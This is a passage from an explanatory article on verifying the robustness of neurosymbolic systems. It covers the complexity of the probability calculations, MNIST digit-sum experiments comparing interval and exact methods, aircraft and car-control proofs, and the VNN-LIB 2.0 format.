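| 2 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.65–0.85 |
| 3 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.54–0.84 |
| 4 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.44–0.84 |

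With four concepts, the rule's probability is above 0.5 throughout the box, but the interval bound falls below 0.5, so the verifier cannot certify the system.

### Guessing a corner and counting the worlds

If the rules have not yet been compiled, finding the exact range combines two hard problems, search and counting. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, the published version of their preprint, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) show that a yes-or-no form of the core calculation is NP^PP-complete. PP is a class of yes-or-no problems that includes deciding whether more than half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a formula, which amounts to counting the satisfying assignments. A problem is in NP^PP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution with the help of a second program that solves PP problems. Here the proposed solution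 is a corner of the box, and checking it requires a weighted model count.

A special case shows why no shortcut is likely. Suppose the attacker fully controls some concepts, so that their probabilities range from 0 to 1, while all other concepts are fixed at 0.5, like coin tosses. Each corner then sets every controlled concept to true or false, and the formula's probability is the share of coin-toss outcomes that satisfy it. This probability can exceed one half only if some setting of the controlled concepts makes the formula true for more than half of the outcomes. Deciding whether such a setting exists is E-MAJSAT, a standard NP^PP-complete problem.

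The preprint instead calls the calculation NP^#P-hard. The two classes are the same, because a program can find an exact count by solving a series of majority problems. But the preprint's argument covers only the obvious method, which tries the corners and counts the worlds for each. Showing that one method is slow does not prove that every method is, so the published result is a real improvement.

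Compiling the rules removes the counting, but the verifier still has to search the corners for every image, a problem that Manginas and colleagues describe as NP-hard.

### From two digits to six

To measure the cost, the researchers trained a small convolutional network to read single MNIST digits with 98 per cent accuracy. They grouped the 10,000 test images into sums of two to six digits and used each image once, so there were 5,000 sums of two digits but only about 1,670 of six. They tested L-infinity radii of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and compared three methods:

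- Intervals throughout: auto_LiRPA carried ranges from the pixels to the probability of each sum, using a single processor thread.
- Exact reasoning: auto_LiRPA bounded the network with intervals, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi then found the exact extremes of the circuit's polynomial, using up to 1,024 threads.
- Exact verification of the network: Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, checked only the digit network, because it did not support several operations in the full system, including the softmax.

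Each of the fifteen combinations of radius and number of digits had a limit of 72 hours, and the interval method finished them all. At a radius of 0.01, exact reasoning settled no sums of five or six digits. At 0.001, it settled fewer than 5 per cent of the six-digit sums, taking an average of more than 50 minutes for each one settled if it processed them one after another.

The table shows the results at a radius of 0.001. The "predicted" column is explained below.

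| Digits | Proved robust, exact reasoning | Proved robust, intervals | Predicted | Average range for the correct sum, exact reasoning | Average range, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | – | 0.871–0.981 | 0.871–0.982 |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% | 86.2% | 0.815–0.972 | 0.815–0.974 |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% | 82.1% | 0.764–0.962 | 0.763–0.965 |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% | 78.1% | 0.731–0.928 | 0.716–0.958 |

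The loss from using intervals grows from zero at two digits to 1.64 percentage points at five, which Manginas and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate in larger circuits. The five-digit loss is uncertain because the percentages for four and five digits don't correspond to whole numbers of sums. For example, 78.31 per cent of the 2,000 five-digit sums would be 1,566.2. The researchers may have averaged several runs or left some sums out. If the two methods covered different sums, that difference may explain part of the gap.

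Addition is also an unusually easy case for intervals. The probability of a sum can be written using only additions and multiplications, as in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 for the sum 1. Without subtractions, raising a digit probability cannot lower any term, so intervals give the exact range over the box for any number of digits. The small differences in the table must therefore have another cause, such as subtractions in the compiled circuit or extra conditions in the solver. A rule such as "an odd number of concepts is true" would be a much harder test of the interval method.

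### Most of the loss comes before the reasoning

The number of images in each sum explains the fall from 91 to 78 per cent. If the verifier certifies each digit independently with probability 0.952, it certifies both digits of a pair with probability 0.952², or 90.6 per cent. The third, fourth and fifth powers give the predictions in the table, all within one point of the results for exact reasoning. The addition rule therefore neither helped nor hurt. It can't correct a misread digit, because changing any one digit changes the sum. The predicted sum must rarely have changed when every digit kept its most probable reading, probably because the network was nearly certain of most digits.

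The exact reasoning step still depends on the ranges it is given for the network's outputs, which were computed with intervals. A network with 98 per cent accuracy reads all five digits correctly in about 90.4 per cent of sums, but exact reasoning certified 78.3 per cent. The gap of about 12 points consists of sums on which either the network is not robust or its interval bounds are too loose. This gap is about seven times the loss from using intervals in the circuit, so tightening the network's bounds would probably help more than solving the reasoning step exactly.

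An attack on the same images, or a complete verifier for the network, could have shown which digits were fragile and which failed verification only because the bounds were loose. The researchers ran one such verifier, Marabou, on 100 test images but reported only its running time, which averaged 314 seconds per image. At that rate, a sum of five digits would take about 26 minutes, excluding the softmax and the addition.

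It is also a poor guide to how long exact verification of a network takes today. In the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled most of the queries about much larger CIFAR-100 networks, with a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds per query on a graphics processor.

As in the driving test, a radius of 0.001 is probably only a quarter of a grey level. The largest radius, 0.01, would allow a pixel to change by two whole levels, but the preprint gives only running times for it, not the share of sums proved robust.

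### Tighter bounds without a full search

A verifier can also tighten intervals by splitting the box, as branch and bound does for ReLUs. In the two-concept example, splitting the range of x at 0.85 narrows the interval result from [0.65, 0.85] to [0.655, 0.84], and further splits approach the true range. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2025) uses splitting to refine lower and upper bounds on a related quantity, the probability that a network's output meets a condition when its input is random. Its method reduced solving times on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds, and it is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. In a neurosymbolic system, the probabilities come from the network's uncertainty about concepts instead of from random inputs, so the method would need adapting.

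There is more room to tighten the network's own bounds. The sampling method of Marzari and colleagues would tighten them, but they would no longer be certain to hold, whereas certified training would keep the guarantee. The digit network and the circuit form one differentiable graph, so a developer could train the network to raise the lower bound on the probability of the correct sum.

For complicated rules, even the initial compilation may require too much computation. AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes partial circuits that cover only some of the worlds in which a formula is true, and so give a lower bound on its probability. Its example is the formula "(not a or c) and (b or c)", which is true whenever c is true, and also when a and c are false and b is true. A circuit that covers only the worlds where c is true gives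 the probability of c, which is never higher than the formula's probability.

AIhub discusses these circuits as a way to train networks, but they would also suit verification. If the probability of c stays above 0.5 throughout the ball, so does the formula's, and the verifier can ignore the rest of the formula. To get an upper bound on the probability of a rival answer, the verifier can compute a lower bound from a partial circuit for the answer's negation and subtract it from 1.

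A European project, NeSySCALE, aims for a similar compromise between speed and certainty. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it will replace full counting with a depth-first search that has formal guarantees on the approximation error. One intended use is monitoring hospital patients for sepsis. The error guarantee could support a certificate. If each approximate probability is off by at most 0.01, an answer with a verified lead of more than 0.02 also leads in the exact probabilities. But even approximating a weighted model count with a guarantee is NP-hard in general.

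### Two aircraft and their pilots

Other verifiers for neurosymbolic systems use exact solvers and prove different kinds of properties. The ACAS Xu proofs covered the networks' advice but not whether aircraft that follow it stay apart. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) addressed that kind of question for VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises pilots on how fast to climb or descend.

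In the model, two aircraft each carry nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Every second, a network selects a new advisory, ordinary control logic determines which accelerations the pilot may choose, and equations of motion update the aircraft's positions. The aircraft start less than 100 feet apart vertically, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. One property requires that a pilot can get the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, whatever the other pilot does.

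Akintunde and colleagues translate the whole system into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 record the state of each ReLU and the pilots' choices. If each pilot has two options per second, there are four combinations per second and about a million histories after ten seconds. They limit the number of steps because, without a limit, no algorithm can settle every case. Even with a limit, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP.

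Their method requires every part of the system to be piecewise linear (made up of straight pieces). The product of two varying probabilities is not piecewise linear, so the method cannot express the probability of a digit sum exactly. The method uses only the network's top choice and discards the network's uncertainty. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends this line of work to systems with any number of agents by reducing them to systems with a bounded number.

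### Networks inside the specification

Xie and colleagues modified Marabou to check both networks together, so that it could verify conditions such as the stop-sign rule. To keep this feasible, they used networks with at most three hidden layers of 35 units and reduced the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. The verifier settled nearly all of the 2,200 problems within the limit of 30 minutes each.

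One property required the main network to recognise every image that the second network identified as a given class. The verifier found counterexamples for the digit networks in every case it settled, and proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks. But the researchers suspect these proofs are vacuous, because the second network probably never detected the sign at such a low resolution.

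A second network can also restrict a proof to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, and considered only images that it reconstructed accurately. Counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas without this condition they were mostly random noise. The restriction is only as reliable as the autoencoder. The specification language also cannot express the sum of the probabilities of possible worlds.

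### A proof that a car stays on the road

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, split a proof between two kinds of tool. An automatic verifier checks the network, and a proof assistant, a program that checks human-written proofs, covers everything around it. Their example is a car on a straight road that extends 3 units either side of its centre. A crosswind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Marabou has to prove that for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

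|c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

This condition is enough to keep the car on the road. By the equations of motion, the next position is twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the change in wind, plus c. The condition means that c equals y − 2x plus an error below 1.25. When this is substituted for c, the positions cancel except for the reading errors, which are up to 0.25 each and add at most 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75. The change in wind adds at most 1, so the car's distance from the centre is less than 1 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the same argument applies at the following step.

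Because the same argument applies at each step, the result holds for any number of steps, whereas the aircraft proofs cover only a fixed number. The user writes the network's condition once, in metres, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou, a loss function for training and code for the proof assistant Agda. Training with this loss makes the network more likely to meet the condition but does not guarantee it, so Marabou still has to check the trained network. The Agda proof assumes that Vehicle's report that the network passed is correct. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network, and the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

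Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy example. Vehicle cannot prove anything about networks that Marabou cannot, and it rejects nonlinear conditions, such as products of probabilities, and conditions that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". The researchers also consider Vehicle hard to apply to computer vision, where nobody can state exactly what a correct answer is. The digit-addition method avoids that difficulty by starting from labelled images, but it proves nothing about what a system does over time.

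### A standard language for several networks

Until 2026, the standard format for verification problems could not describe several networks at once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds multiple networks, multiple inputs and outputs, access to hidden layers, and nonlinear operations, and it precisely defines the format's grammar and meaning. The format can now express a property such as "if one network detects a stop sign, the other must brake", and a small arithmetic circuit could be written in the property instead of the network file.

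All 24 sets of problems in the 2026 competition's main track came in both the old and new formats. Four sets in a second track, with 50 queries each, used only the new format. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most problems in the new format and used the old version when a problem included something they didn't support. The organisers plan to use only the new format next year.

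The tools are also becoming more general. PyRAT now handles relations between several networks and inputs, and α,β-CROWN can split on many nonlinear operations besides ReLUs, which might tighten its bounds on the softmax and on a circuit's multiplications. NNV3, the latest version of a verifier from Vanderbilt University, covers video, fairness, networks that process graphs, and changes to a network's weights. None of the competition's 30 sets of problems combined networks with probabilistic rules, so its results don't show how well these tools would handle larger reasoning circuits.
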